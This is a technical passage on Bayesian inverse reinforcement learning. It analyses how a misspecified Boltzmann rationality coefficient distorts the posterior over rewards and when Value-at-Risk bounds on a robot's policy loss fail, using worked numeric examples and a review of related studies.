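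Jonnavittula and Losey study a different error, in which the robot misjudges what the person is physically able to demonstrate. For example, someone may spill coffee because they can't steer a robot arm well enough to keep the cup upright. In their analysis, people always choose the best option they have, so each demonstration either rules a reward out or leaves it fully possible. A robot that assumes the person had extra options rules out at least as many rewards as it should. If all rewards started equally likely, the entropy of its posterior can't be higher than the ideal learner's. This reasoning doesn't apply to a finite β̂, which gives rewards different weights instead of keeping or discarding them.

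Ghosal and colleagues' proof that the posterior grows more confident as β̂ increases compares two extremes. When β̂ is 0, the posterior equals the prior, which has maximum entropy if it is uniform. As β̂ goes to infinity, the posterior rules out every reward under which the chosen option isn't the best. This doesn't show that entropy falls steadily in between. It doesn't even show that entropy ends up lower, because the chosen option may be the best under every candidate reward.

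The rug costs of 4 and 3.1 are such a case, since moving down is the correct choice under both. The table shows the probability the learner gives to the cost of 4, starting from an even prior.

| Assumed β̂ | After one move down | After ten moves down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.994 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.991 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.958 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

As β̂ increases, the posterior sharpens and then flattens. When β̂ is very low, people's moves provide almost no evidence about their preferences. When it is around 3, someone who gained only 0.1 by moving down would often move right by mistake, so ten moves down in a row suggest a bigger gain. At 50, a person would almost always move down whether the gain was 0.1 or 1, so the same ten moves provide little evidence about which it was.

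The effect is small for one move but large for ten. It also means that a coefficient that is too low can make a posterior overconfident. Suppose the true coefficient is 50 and the rug costs 3.1. There is then a 94% chance that all ten trips start with a move down, and if they do, a learner that assumes a coefficient of 3 will become more than 99% sure of the wrong cost. The error does no harm in this room, where walking around the rug is best at either cost. It could do harm if the robot used the learned reward in another room where the best route depended on the cost.

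The proposition does contain a result that holds generally, about rewards that conflict with a demonstration. Take a choice from m options that falls short of the best one by Δ under reward R₁ and is the best under reward R₂. Then

posterior odds of R₁ against R₂ ≤ prior odds × m × exp(−β̂Δ).

Once β̂ is large enough, raising it further quickly eliminates rewards under which the demonstration is a mistake. Among the rewards that agree with the demonstration, a higher β̂ can sharpen or flatten the posterior.

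Overestimating β is most dangerous when the demonstration was a mistake, because the learner then eliminates the true reward. Brown and Niekum saw this in their grids when they assumed a coefficient of 50 for a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. They describe the result as overfitting to the noise in the demonstrations.

### Measurements on larger problems

A standard measure of how far a wrong coefficient moves the posterior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior under the true coefficient. It is 0 when the two posteriors are identical and grows without limit as the learner's probability for a cost that is likely under the correct posterior approaches zero. For the same two-to-one split between costs of 4 and 2, with a true coefficient of 1, the divergence is 0.07 if the learner assumes 0.2 and 0.77 if it assumes 5. Both guesses are wrong by a factor of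 five, but the higher one produces a divergence about eleven times as large, because it nearly rules out a cost that has a probability of 0.27 under the correct posterior.

Jeon and colleagues used the same measure in a simulation where a person could either correct a robot's path or switch it off. Their learner treated the person's choice between the two as evidence about the reward, and modeled that choice with a separate rationality coefficient. They tried assumed coefficients from 0 to 10 and averaged the results over 50 random rewards. When the person chose the kind of feedback at random (a true coefficient of 0), assuming a higher coefficient moved the posterior a long way. When the true coefficient was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, the divergence was very low.

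A likely reason is the saturation seen in the table above. Once both coefficients imply that the person nearly always picks the better kind of feedback, it hardly matters which coefficient the learner uses. The experiment covers only the choice between kinds of feedback, so it doesn't establish the size of the effect for ordinary demonstrations. It does show that the size of an error in β is a poor predictor of the size of the error in the posterior, since going from 0 to 2.5 can matter far more than going from 5 to 7.5.

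Bajgar and colleagues varied the coefficient for demonstrations. They picked four values that produced visibly different behaviour on their grids, from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL 30 times with each combination of true and assumed value. They then compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the truly best action in held-out states. With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable demonstrator than the real one.

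This result is surprising because, if the prior is correct and the learner computes the posterior exactly, no other β̂ can give better predictions on average than the true β, as scored by the log probability assigned to what actually happens. The advantage of a lower value therefore probably comes from QVIRL's approximations, the prior, or the different score that Bajgar and colleagues used. Their score also measures how well the learner predicts actions, not the width of the posterior, so a learner could score well and still be overconfident about the reward.

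### Counting a demonstration twice

Repeating a demonstration can sharpen the posterior in much the same way as raising β̂. With rug costs of 4 and 2, three moves down at a β̂ of 1 give a probability of 0.953, and so does one move down at a β̂ of 3. In this example, m copies of a move have the same effect as one copy with a coefficient of mβ̂. A learner that counts one decision as several therefore reaches the same posterior as if it had assumed a more rational person. This can easily happen when software reads a joystick ten times a second, because one decision to push left becomes a series of nearly identical state-action pairs, and the likelihood treats each of them as a separate choice.

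Brown and Niekum's removal of duplicate state-action pairs guards against a related problem. Their first grids had 81 cells and no end state, and each demonstration lasted 100 steps. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given cell, at least 19 of those steps must repeat an earlier pair, and probably many more do as it circles the best terrain. At an assumed coefficient of 100, the repeated pairs could easily outweigh the rest of the demonstration.

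Deleting duplicates makes sense when they record the same decision, but it throws away evidence when they record separate ones. Suppose the three trips in the six-cell room were independent and β̂ is correctly set to 1. Deleting the repeats then makes the posterior too flat, even though the coefficient is right. If all three trips start with a move down, deletion leaves one move and lowers the posterior from 0.953 to 0.73. If they split two to one, it leaves one move each way and lowers the posterior from 0.73 to 0.50.

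Repeating demonstrations and raising β̂ can affect the posterior differently when the candidate rewards agree about the best action. With rug costs of 4 and 3.1, ten moves down at a β̂ of 5 give the higher cost a probability of 0.991, but one move down at a β̂ of 50 gives it 0.50. If the prior is uniform, repeating a whole set of demonstrations never increases the posterior's entropy, because it multiplies every difference in log-likelihood by the same number. Confidence therefore grows steadily with repetition, whereas Ghosal and colleagues claimed that it grows steadily with β̂.

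Raising β̂ and giving each observation more weight are almost interchangeable when β̂ times the difference in value is small, because the log-likelihood then changes nearly in proportion to β̂. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) relies on a similar parallel for people's preferences between pairs of model outputs. It gives each comparison its own β based on the label's likely reliability, and describes this as reweighting the observations. The parallel is looser when differences in reward are large. A higher β then adds a lot to the penalty for a label that contradicts the reward and almost nothing to the evidence from one that agrees with it, whereas a higher weight multiplies both by the same factor.

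## Do more demonstrations correct a wrong coefficient?

More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty from limited data, but they don't correct a wrong β̂, because the learner interprets every choice with that same coefficient. As choices accumulate, the posterior narrows around the reward that makes the assumed model fit best, which can be far from the person's actual reward.

### One unknown weight

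Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, a and b, and a learner estimates w, how much better a is than b. The learner starts with a uniform prior over w from −1 to 1. It models the person as choosing a with probability σ(β̂w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The true values are w* = 0.8 and β* = 1, so the person chooses a with probability σ(0.8), or about 69% of the time.

The learner can infer only that percentage from the choices. The model reproduces it when β̂w equals 0.8, so the best-fitting weight is 0.8/β̂. The table shows the posteriors when 69% of the observed choices are a. Each range is the shortest one that holds 95% of the posterior probability.

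| Assumed β̂ | Best-fitting weight | Range after 100 choices | Range after 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 (not allowed) | 0.49 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.19 |

With a β̂ of 5, the posterior after 100 choices is close to a bell curve centred on 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.043. The true weight, 0.8, is about 15 standard deviations away. A bell curve isn't accurate that far out, but the exact posterior density at 0.8 is still only about 10⁻²⁸ times the density at 0.16.

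With a β̂ of 0.5, the best-fitting weight is outside the allowed range. Even at a weight of 1, the model predicts that the person will choose a only 62% of the time, so the posterior concentrates near 1. After 100 choices, the posterior range still contains 0.8 but is slightly narrower than under the correct coefficient. After 1,000 choices, the learner assigns only 0.03% probability to weights of 0.8 or less.

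A low coefficient therefore shifts the posterior as well as widening it. If the prior had allowed larger weights, the posterior after 100 choices would have centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.43, twice the value under the correct coefficient. The true weight would be within two standard deviations of the centre. After 1,000 choices it would be almost six standard deviations away, because the posterior narrows but its centre does not move.

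### Where the posterior settles

The general result goes back to Berk in 1966. As Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain, a posterior under a wrong model has no true parameter value to find. Under suitable conditions it settles on the value whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of the data. For a learner that watches choices, this is the reward R that minimises

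E_s [ Σ_a p₀(a|s) × log( p₀(a|s) / p(a|s, R, β̂) ) ],

where p₀ gives the person's actual choice probabilities, p gives the model's, and E_s averages over the situations in which the learner sees the person choose. Demonstrations from a different mix of situations can therefore lead to a different reward, even if the person hasn't changed.

The divergence also determines how fast the posterior moves away from the true weight. On average, each choice changes the log odds between two rewards by the difference between their divergences. With a β̂ of 5, the divergence is 0 at a weight of 0.16 and 0.64 at the true weight of 0.8. Ten choices make the true weight about 600 times less likely than 0.16, and 100 choices raise that factor to the tenth power. With a β̂ of 0.5, the log odds of the true weight against a weight of 1 fall by only 0.008 per choice, so the same drop takes about 80 times as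 many choices.

The result holds only under some conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove it for a broad class of models, including ones with infinitely many parameters, in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013), by Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, gives examples that show why it isn't enough for the prior to give some probability to the neighbourhood of the best fit.

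*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the usual smoothness conditions with the requirement that the log-likelihood and the log prior both be concave. The one-weight model meets this requirement. Models of longer tasks may not, because Q* is a maximum over policies, and the best policy can change as the reward weights change. The likelihood can then have several peaks, and the learner may need many demonstrations to settle on one.

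### The width of the posterior

Even if we care only about the best-fitting reward, the posterior can misstate how precisely the demonstrations identify it. The reason involves two quantities, which Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, calls D and V. D is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit, with its sign reversed to make it positive. V is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope there, across repeated sets of demonstrations. With many demonstrations,

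- the posterior's covariance is approximately D⁻¹;
- the best-fitting estimate varies between repetitions with covariance D⁻¹VD⁻¹.

The second expression is called the sandwich formula because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹. Huber (1967) and White (1982) developed it for maximum-likelihood estimates. If the model is correct, D equals V and both expressions reduce to D⁻¹, so the posterior has the right width. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in 2012 that a posterior under a wrong model still has covariance D⁻¹, even when D and V differ. Its intervals can then have coverage far below the stated probability. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) points out that they can also be too wide.

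In the one-weight example with a β̂ of 5, the learner's interval has the right width but is centered on the wrong weight. A weight of 0.16 reproduces the 69% exactly, so D and V are equal and comparing them cannot reveal the error. If we repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the learner's intervals would contain 0.16 and practically none would contain the true weight, 0.8.

The posterior's width is wrong, however, when software records one decision as several. If it records every decision ten times, D grows tenfold, but V grows a hundredfold because the ten copies all err in the same direction. The posterior's standard deviation is then too small by a factor of √10, and a 95% interval contains the best-fitting weight only 46% of the time. The posterior is too wide if a person deliberately spreads their choices so that option a comes up 69 times in every 100. The estimate then barely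 varies between sets of 100 choices, but the posterior is as wide as if each choice were independent.

### When the ranking of policies survives

The weights of 0.16 and 1 are both wrong, but a is better than b under both, so a robot that only has to choose between these options would choose correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove a much more general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator with the wrong coefficient still recovers a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds even if the true coefficient depends on the person's reward, so people who want different things may also differ in how carefully they choose. They also prove that no other error in the model of the demonstrator is guaranteed to preserve the whole ranking.

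The proof uses the trade-off between β and the size of the reward. With unlimited demonstrations, the learner knows the probability of every action in every state, so it recovers the true differences in Q* multiplied by β*/β̂. This rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. The learner may also add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving, which changes neither the demonstrations nor the ranking.

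The theorem is consistent with the table because it concerns the order of policies, while the table concerns the size of the reward, which matters for bounding a loss. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't limit how wrong the ranking may be after five demonstrations.

It also requires that the learner's model can reproduce the person's behaviour with some reward that the learner allows. Skalse and Abate show that their results carry over to restricted sets of rewards, but the reward that reproduces the behaviour must then be in the restricted set. With a β̂ of 0.5, the one-weight learner doesn't meet this requirement, since no weight up to 1 gives a 69% chance of choosing a in its model. If the scale of the reward is fixed, a coefficient that is too high also breaks the requirement, and with several weights the ranking can change.

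Suppose a person is offered an apple or nothing half the time, and a pear or nothing the other half. An apple is worth 0.8 to them and a pear 0.2, and their β* is 1. They take the apple 69% of the time when it is offered, and the pear 55%. The learner requires the absolute values of the two weights to sum to 1, and it sees unlimited choices.

| Assumed β̂ | Inferred value of an apple | Inferred value of a pear |
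|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

If β̂ is 5, the model predicts that someone who values apples at 0.8 will turn down far fewer than the 31% they actually turn down, so the learner moves some of the value to pears. If β̂ is 0.5, the person takes more apples than the model predicts even at a value of 1, so the learner gives all the value to apples.

Both learners can now choose badly. If the values of several fruits add up, one apple (0.8) is better than three pears (0.6), but the learner with a β̂ of 5 prefers the pears because it values them at 0.94 and the apple at 0.69. Five pears (1.0) are better than one apple, but the learner with a β̂ of 0.5 prefers the apple. More demonstrations would only make both learners surer of these preferences. If the scale had been free, the learner with a β̂ of 5 would have inferred values of 0.16 for an apple and 0.04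 for a pear, which keep the correct ratio of four to one.

### Errors in other parts of the model

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how large the error in the reward can become. It measures the error with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, usually about 0.5 when they are unrelated, and 1 when their rankings are opposite. A wrong β by itself gives a distance of 0 if the reward's scale is free. With any error in the discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities, however small, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

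The discount result comes from rewards that differ in ways the demonstrations can't show. Suppose a robot can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate stop. Add 90 to the reward for entering the stop and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the value of this route doesn't change, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the route becomes worse by 5. Multiplying both changes by 1,000 makes it worse by 5,000 at 0.95, but still doesn't affect the behavior of someone with a factor of 0.9. A learner with the wrong discount factor may infer a reward in which such differences outweigh everything the person cares about.

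Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann model can't guarantee a good inferred reward when the observed behaviour deviates slightly from the model. With a β of 1, a person with a weight of 0.01 chooses option a 50.25% of the time, and a person with a weight of −0.01 chooses it 49.75% of the time. They have opposite preferences, but a change of half a percentage point in behaviour makes one look like the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve this in general, because nearly all of that size can come from parts of the reward that don't affect any decision.

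These are worst-case results, and they allow very contrived rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also begin with a bad case, for tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost identically to the model in every state but strongly favours tiny ranges of actions around those in the data. The error in the learner's best estimate can then be a large fraction of the maximum possible. They consider such a person unlikely, because the construction depends on which actions the demonstrations contain.

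Their positive result assumes that the log probability of each action curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model,

where both the person and the model use the true reward. The one-weight example meets this condition, so we can see how much the bound says about a wrong β̂. For a β̂ of 1.2 and unlimited choices, it limits the error in the weight to 0.17, and the actual error is 0.13. For a β̂ of 5, it limits the squared error to 7.7, although no squared error in this example can be larger than 4. The bound is therefore informative about a small mistake in the coefficient but not about a large one.

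Hong and colleagues also tested biases other than a wrong β. In their grids, the person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past dangerous lava to a goal worth more, and moves went astray 30% of the time. They simulated people who underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards, and computed the learner's estimate from exact behaviour rather than a sample of it. Small biases led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. In a moon-landing game with a model of 10 real players, the error was also smaller when the learner's model was closer to the players' behaviour.

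Skalse and Abate object that the positive result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real tasks don't have, and that it's unclear how often the curvature condition holds. They also note that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite ways. The experiments are still useful evidence that ordinary biases needn't be disastrous, but each involved inferring only one number, so the inferred reward could go wrong in only a few ways.

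### A person with no true coefficient

A person who acts at random 20% of the time, like the demonstrator in Brown and Niekum's experiment, has no true β, because the best-fitting β depends on how much the options differ in value. The table shows the best-fitting β for different mixtures of two value gaps, assuming that each choice is between two options, the true reward is known, and the number of observed choices is unlimited.

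| Share of decisions with a gap of 1 (the rest have a gap of 0.1) | Best-fitting β |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 0% | 22 |

None of the mixed cases fits well. With equal shares, a β of 2.6 predicts that the person will pick the better option 93% of the time when the gap is 1 and 57% of the time when it is 0.1, but the person picks it 90% of the time in both cases. The posterior for β would also be slightly too narrow. By the sandwich formula, its 95% interval would contain the best-fitting value about 90% of the time. That is a small problem compared with how much the best-fitting value depends on the task. It could change from 2.6 to 13 if the same person demonstrated a task with more close decisions.

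Skalse and Abate also prove that a Boltzmann learner with unlimited data, free to choose any reward function, will still identify the best policies for the environment where the person was observed if that person takes every action with positive probability and the best actions most often. This covers a person who errs at random, provided they choose equally often among equally good actions.

The learner still can't tell which decisions matter most to this person. With a β̂ of 1, it infers a gap of 2.2 in both kinds of decision, although one true gap is ten times the other. If a robot can get only one of the two decisions right, the learned reward gives it no reason to choose the one that matters more.

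### Weakening the evidence instead of lowering β̂

One remedy for an overconfident posterior is to give the data less weight. Tempered, or generalised, Bayesian updating does this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior.

Tempering with η = 1 is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0.5, 100 choices count as 50. Like repeating a demonstration, tempering is not equivalent to changing β̂. For a choice of a in the one-weight example, tempering replaces σ(β̂w) with σ(β̂w)^η, while multiplying β̂ by η gives σ(ηβ̂w).

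When β̂ is 5, the weight is 0.8 and η is 0.2, lowering β̂ to 1 gives probabilities of 0.69 for a and 0.31 for b. Tempering gives 0.996 and 0.448, which have the same ratio but sum to 1.44, so they are no longer probabilities of the person choosing each option. Tempering only multiplies the whole log-likelihood by 0.2, so its peak stays at a weight of 0.16. Lowering β̂ to 1 changes the predicted frequencies and moves the peak to 0.8.

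After 100 choices, tempering with an η of 0.2 raises the posterior's standard deviation from 0.043 to 0.097, but the true weight is still more than six standard deviations away. Bringing it within two would require an η of about 0.02, which makes 100 choices count as two. With 10,000 choices, η would have to be about 0.0002, so no fixed η keeps the true weight within two standard deviations as demonstrations accumulate.

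Tempering works well when the posterior has the right centre but the wrong width. If software records each decision ten times, setting η to 0.1 cancels the duplication exactly. In Wu and Martin's example, a statistician estimates the mean of a bell curve but assumes the wrong spread. Setting η to the assumed variance divided by the true variance corrects the intervals. The true variance is unknown in practice, so they compared four methods of choosing η from the data. Two kept coverage at 95% throughout this example, and the other two fell short when the assumed spread was badly wrong.

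Wu and Martin also tested a model closer to the Boltzmann one. They used a logistic curve to estimate how much a patient's measurements must improve before the patient reports feeling better, but generated the data from a curve of a different shape. When the two shapes were similar, coverage was reasonable but got worse as the sample grew. When the shapes were very different, all four methods did badly, because the wrong curve had shifted the estimate as well as changing the width of the interval around it.

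The method that did best overall resamples the data many times and adjusts η until the intervals contain the original best fit, rather than the true value, as often as they should. For the learner with a β̂ of 5, the interval around 0.16 already has about the right coverage of the best fit, so the method would leave η close to 1.

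## When does a wrong coefficient make the bound fail?

A 95% bound fails when the robot's true loss is higher than the bound. A policy that is optimal under the human's true reward has zero loss, and the bound is never negative, so the bound always holds for that policy. It can fail only if the robot's policy is suboptimal and the posterior gives at least 95% probability to rewards under which that policy loses less than it does under the true reward. A wrong coefficient can cause both conditions at once, but the posterior can also be badly wrong without the bound failing.

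### Noisy demonstrations on a grid

Brown and Niekum (2018) tested how the assumed coefficient affects the bound. At each step, their simulated demonstrator took an optimal action with 80% probability and a random action otherwise. For several assumed coefficients, they computed the 95% Value-at-Risk bound on 200 random grids and counted how often it was above the true loss. For coefficients above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts. At 50, it often fell below the true loss.

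The bound tightened as the coefficient rose, whether or not it still held. Choosing the coefficient that gives the tightest bound therefore tends to lead to one at which the bound fails. The researchers could see the failures because they had generated the true rewards themselves, which nobody can do for a real person.

A coefficient of 50 causes trouble because it makes even a single mistake look very unlikely under the true reward. If the random action comes from all four possible moves and only one move is best, this demonstrator makes a mistake in about 15 of every 100 steps, however bad the mistake is. Suppose one of these mistakes is 0.2 worse than the best move. Under the true reward, a learner that assumes 50 gives it a probability of at most exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, while a learner that assumes 10 gives it at most exp(−2), or about 1 in 7. With the higher coefficient, a few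 such mistakes can make the learner favour a reward under which they were sensible moves. The robot then adopts the mistakes as goals, and its posterior shows almost no loss from pursuing them.

Deleting repeated state-action pairs may have made this worse by giving rare mistakes more weight. The experiment also covers only one kind of demonstrator. A coefficient of 50 isn't always too high, since 100 gave 98% coverage on the same grids when the demonstrations were perfect. Brown and Niekum left tuning the coefficient to a particular person and task for future work.

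As the coefficient grows without limit, the Boltzmann model becomes a model of a perfect demonstrator. Skalse and Abate show that this limiting model tolerates no misspecification, even with unlimited data, while the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

Information about which demonstrations are bad can stop a learner from treating mistakes as intentions. Brown and colleagues compared their preference-based method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on small grids. Their method always did significantly better when the demonstrations were suboptimal and ranked. It still did better when they also gave Bayesian IRL labels for the best and worst demonstrations. Bayesian IRL did better when there were more than five demonstrations and all were optimal. These comparisons measured the quality of the learned policies, not how often a bound would have held.

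Later tests of coverage have mostly used demonstrators that suited the model. Trinh and colleagues found that their bounds held in almost every environment when they used optimal demonstrations on 5×5 grids. Bajgar and colleagues paired different true and assumed coefficients, but they compared action probabilities rather than bounds. The 2018 result therefore remains important evidence, but it is a qualitative finding about one noisy demonstrator, so we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for other tasks.

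### Three trips as a bound

We can calculate that rate exactly in the six-cell room. As before, the rug costs either 4 or 2, with equal prior probability, and the learner sees the first moves of three trips by a person with a true coefficient of 1. The robot then takes the best route for whichever cost is more probable under the posterior. Its loss is 0 if that cost is correct and 1 otherwise. The 95% bound is therefore 0 when the posterior probability of that cost is at least 0.95, and 1 otherwise.

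| Assumed β̂ | Bound after a two-to-one split | Bound after three identical moves | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 82% |

With a β̂ of 5, the bound is always 0, so it holds only when most of the moves point to the true cost. With a β̂ of 1, it fails only when all three moves point to the wrong cost, which happens 2% of the time. With a β̂ of 0.2, it always holds, but it equals the largest possible loss, so it would hold for any policy.

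Coverage falls in steps as β̂ rises, from 100% below 0.98 to 98% between 0.98 and 2.94, and to 82% above that. A learner that assumes 2.9 has a badly overconfident posterior but the same bounds as a learner that assumes the correct value. At 2.95, a two-to-one split is enough to lower the bound to 0. The change would be more gradual in a task with many possible losses, but the example shows that a bound can stay the same while overconfidence grows, until the posterior crosses the chosen quantile.

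Most of the failures at a β̂ of 5 come from contradictory demonstrations. The majority is wrong in 18% of all sets of three trips, and in 16% of all sets it is wrong by two to one. Under a β̂ of 5, a two-to-one split should occur in only 2% of sets, but it occurs in 59%. After such a split, the learner still assigns a posterior probability of 0.993 to the reward the majority supports. The 99% bound is therefore still 0, so a stricter quantile doesn't help much.

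More trips help in this room. With a β̂ of 5, the bound holds 73% of the time after one trip, 88% after five and 95% after eleven. The learner is still just as overconfident about a lead of one trip, but with more trips the majority is usually right, and the robot usually takes the right route. Having only a few demonstrations is dangerous here because the robot often has the wrong policy and the high coefficient hides this.

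### Judging a policy by the posterior that chose it

Coverage also depends on where the evaluation policy comes from. Suppose the robot ignores the demonstrations and always walks around the rug. A bound computed with a β̂ of 5 then fails only if the rug's true penalty is 2 and most of the demonstrated moves suggest 4. This happens in 9% of trials, so coverage is 91% rather than 82%.

The robot that follows the demonstrations has the better policy, since it loses 1 in 18% of trials, compared with 50% for the fixed policy. But its bound is too low in all of those trials, while the fixed policy's bound is high enough in 82% of the cases where that policy loses something. When the posterior favours the wrong reward, a policy chosen from it has an error that the same posterior can't reveal. If the model were correct, choosing the policy from the posterior would not weaken the guarantee.

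Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red terrain, they started with the best policy under the most likely reward and repeatedly changed the one action that reduced the 99% bound most. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not how much worse, and the resulting policy avoided red as a precaution. This precaution protects only against rewards that still have appreciable probability under the posterior. If a high β̂ has eliminated the rewards that make red much worse, avoiding the red cells does not lower the bound.

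Bajgar and colleagues illustrate how strongly such a comparison can depend on the policy, even when β is correct. Under the reference posterior, the truly best policy had an average return of −4.1 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy computed from that posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the truly best policy didn't avoid the states whose rewards were still unknown. A policy computed from the posterior does avoid them, which helps if the posterior is right about where the dangers could be.

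### Decisions that depend on the size of a reward

In the room, more demonstrations eventually made the bound hold because a wrong coefficient didn't change which cost they supported. The example with one unknown weight is different. Option a is worth 0.8 more than option b, and the person, with a true coefficient of 1, chooses a about 69% of the time. Suppose the robot must now decide whether to give up a known amount of reward to get a instead of b. It should do so if that amount is less than 0.8.

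The table assumes that the observed share is exactly 69%, with no sampling error, and that the robot acts on the most probable weight.

| Cost | Assumed β̂ | Choices observed | Robot's decision | 95% bound | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | Pay | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 | Don't pay | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 | Don't pay | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 100 | Pay | 0.41 | 0.1 |
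| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Pay | 0 | 0.1 |

With a β̂ of 5, the posterior is centred on 0.16 and puts almost no probability on weights above 0.5. The robot therefore appears to lose nothing by refusing to pay, although it gives up a gain of 0.3.

With a β̂ of 0.5, the learner instead overestimates the weight. After 100 choices, the posterior is still wide enough for the bound to hold. After 1,000, the posterior puts only 2% probability on weights below 0.9, so the bound falls to 0. It then fails, because the robot gives up 0.9 for something worth 0.8.

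If we repeated the experiment many times, the bounds in the second and fifth rows would fail practically every time, so their failure here is not due to an unlucky sample. With the correct coefficient, the bound for a cost of 0.5 would hold in about 95% of repetitions. Unlike in the room, both learners with a wrong coefficient become certain of a reward that gives the wrong decision.

The bound fails in the same way for the choice between apples and pears, which involves no outside cost. After enough demonstrations, the learner that prefers three pears to one apple and the learner that prefers one apple to five pears both compute a bound of 0, although each choice loses 0.2.

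A learner that could also infer the scale of the reward would avoid these mistakes, but a bound in reward units would still be unreliable. With many demonstrations and a β̂ five times too high, every inferred policy loss would be a fifth of its true size, so a bound of 0.2 would correspond to a true loss of 1. Normalised regret avoids this problem, but it doesn't protect the bound from a wrong β̂ when the learner fixes the scale of the reward, as Trinh and colleagues do by setting the length of the weight vector to 1.

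A bound can also fail when a robot carries a reward from one environment to another. The learner that assumed a coefficient of 3 for demonstrators with a coefficient of 50 became more than 99% sure that the penalty for crossing the rug is 4, when it is 3.1. That error does no harm in the original room, where the detour has a penalty of 3 and is the better route either way. In a room where the detour has a penalty of 3.5, the robot would still walk around the rug, lose 0.4 compared with crossing it, and report a bound of 0 on that loss.

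Some guarantees account for a wrong coefficient. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds how much a policy loses when a robot learns a reward in some environments and uses it in others. If the assumed temperature is right, the bound for the environments where the expert can demonstrate shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstration rounds. If the temperature is wrong, the results still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove this error, because it depends on the expert. The Value-at-Risk bound has no such term, and adding one would require an estimate of how the real person differs from the model.

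### A wrong posterior with a bound that holds

If there is no penalty, every learner in the one-weight example chooses option a and loses nothing. With β̂ = 5, the bound would pass every test, even though the posterior would almost always fail a test of whether it contains the true reward.

The same coefficient and posterior can be harmless for one use of a robot and harmful for another, because the cost of the decision determines which errors matter. After many choices, a learner with a β̂ of 5 decides wrongly when the cost is between 0.16 and 0.8, and a learner with a β̂ of 0.5 decides wrongly when it is between 0.8 and 1. Outside its range, each learner makes the same decision as it would with the true weight.

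In longer tasks, Skalse and Abate's theorem on identifying the best policies offers the same protection when the data are unlimited and the learner can choose any reward. A robot that acts on the learned reward in the same environment then has no policy loss, so its bound holds whatever the coefficient. The theorem also requires that the person sometimes takes every action, though *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that many reasonable learning algorithms could do without this requirement.

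These conditions limit how reassuring this result is. Three trips provide far from unlimited data, and a fixed-scale reward may not be able to reproduce the person's behaviour. An error in the reward's scale that is harmless in the original environment can lead to a bad decision in another. Skalse and Abate also point out that researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that none of the standard models is robust to a mistake in it. Excellent coverage in the original environment could therefore be weak evidence of coverage in a new one.

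### Stopping after too few demonstrations

A robot can make the problem worse by using the bound to decide when to stop watching. Suppose the robot in the six-cell room keeps watching trips until its 95% bound reaches 0. The true coefficient is again 1, and the rug's penalty is 4 or 2. The table shows how large a lead one move needs before the robot stops, and the average results over many uses of this rule.

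| Assumed β̂ | Lead needed to stop | Average number of trips | Coverage when the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 32 | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The robot with a β̂ of 5 stops after the first trip, whatever the person does. It would have reached 95% coverage by watching eleven trips, but by its own bound one is enough. With a low coefficient, the person must instead demonstrate about five times as often as a correct model would require.

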